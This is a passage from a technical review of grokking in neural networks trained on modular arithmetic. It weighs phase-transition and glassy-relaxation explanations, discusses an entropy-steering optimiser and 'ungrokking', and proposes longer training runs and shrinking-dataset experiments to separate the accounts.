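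Zhang and colleagues also report that test accuracy at maximum entropy is a continuous function of training loss, and argue that a first-order transition would require a jump. This does not follow, because training loss corresponds to energy, not temperature. If heat flows slowly into a sealed flask of ice and water, the share of ice decreases continuously as the energy rises, although melting is first-order. The share jumps only when plotted against temperature. A continuous curve is also compatible with the theory of Rubin and colleagues, in which the network's error changes continuously through the mixed phase. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and data probably explain the disagreement.

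Their experiments on removing the delay are more persuasive. When they held the overall size of the weights at 30, the delay largely disappeared and training stayed close to the states of highest entropy. They also built an optimiser, WanD, that steers training towards such states. WanD and AdamW, the standard optimiser, both generalised after about 2,000 steps, but WanD did so with little delay after fitting the training data. It therefore seems to have removed the delay mostly by fitting the data later, which supports the view that the delay depends on how training moves and not only on which states are favoured. The overall size of the weights rose to about 175 with WanD, so shrinking weights cannot be the only route to generalisation.

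*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adopts the glass interpretation and describes the puzzle that networks trained with AdamW usually stay in memorising states for a long time, even though generalising states are accessible and statistically favoured.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Bi and colleagues reply that the shared crossings, the growing fluctuations and the sharpening fit a transition better than a general slowdown. However, a slowdown could produce some of the same pattern, because every run in their study stopped at 40,000 steps. With batches of 512 pairs, that is more than 10,000 passes through the training set at $p = 53$ but only about 300 at $p = 397$. They treat the average of $m$ over the last 40 logged checkpoints as the final state, but a run that has not grokked by then might still do so later. The delay before grokking grows as $f$ falls, so a fixed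 limit creates an apparent boundary where the delay exceeds it. If the delay depends more steeply on $f$ at larger $p$, this boundary also sharpens as $p$ grows.

The most direct test is to repeat the dense sweep with 10 and 100 times as many steps. If grokking is only relaxation, the crossing should keep moving to smaller training fractions as runs get longer, much as the temperature at which a liquid turns to glass depends on how fast it cools. If the crossing instead marks a transition between equilibrium states, it should settle at a fixed fraction.

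A second test would be to take a network that has already generalised and continue training it on fewer pairs. Below a true transition the memorising state is favoured, so the network should eventually lose its ability to generalise. If the generalising state is favoured at every training fraction, the network should keep that ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues (2023) predicted and confirmed "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when its training set shrinks. They explain it as a competition between two solutions under weight decay. This suggests that the favoured solution does change with the amount of data, but it doesn't show whether that change becomes singular as the system grows.

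The two accounts may then describe different parts of the same process. Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the pairs, a fraction above both crossings that Bi and colleagues report. At that fraction, generalisation can be the favoured state under both accounts, and the entropy map describes how a network reaches it. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but mapping the entropy at fractions from 0.2 to 0.6 and for several primes would make it exact. A transition would appear as a fraction at which the highest-entropy states at low loss stop generalising, and the change would be more abrupt for larger primes.

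A separate question is whether a network has to cross a barrier during the delay. A metastable system changes little until it escapes by chance, whereas a relaxing system changes steadily. The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues change for about 8,000 epochs while the test loss is flat, which favours relaxation in that network. For escape over a single barrier, the spread of the waiting times is about as large as their mean. Recording the delay for each of the 50 starts at a given $p$ and $f$ would therefore show whether networks also relax near the boundary, where a barrier is most likely to matter.
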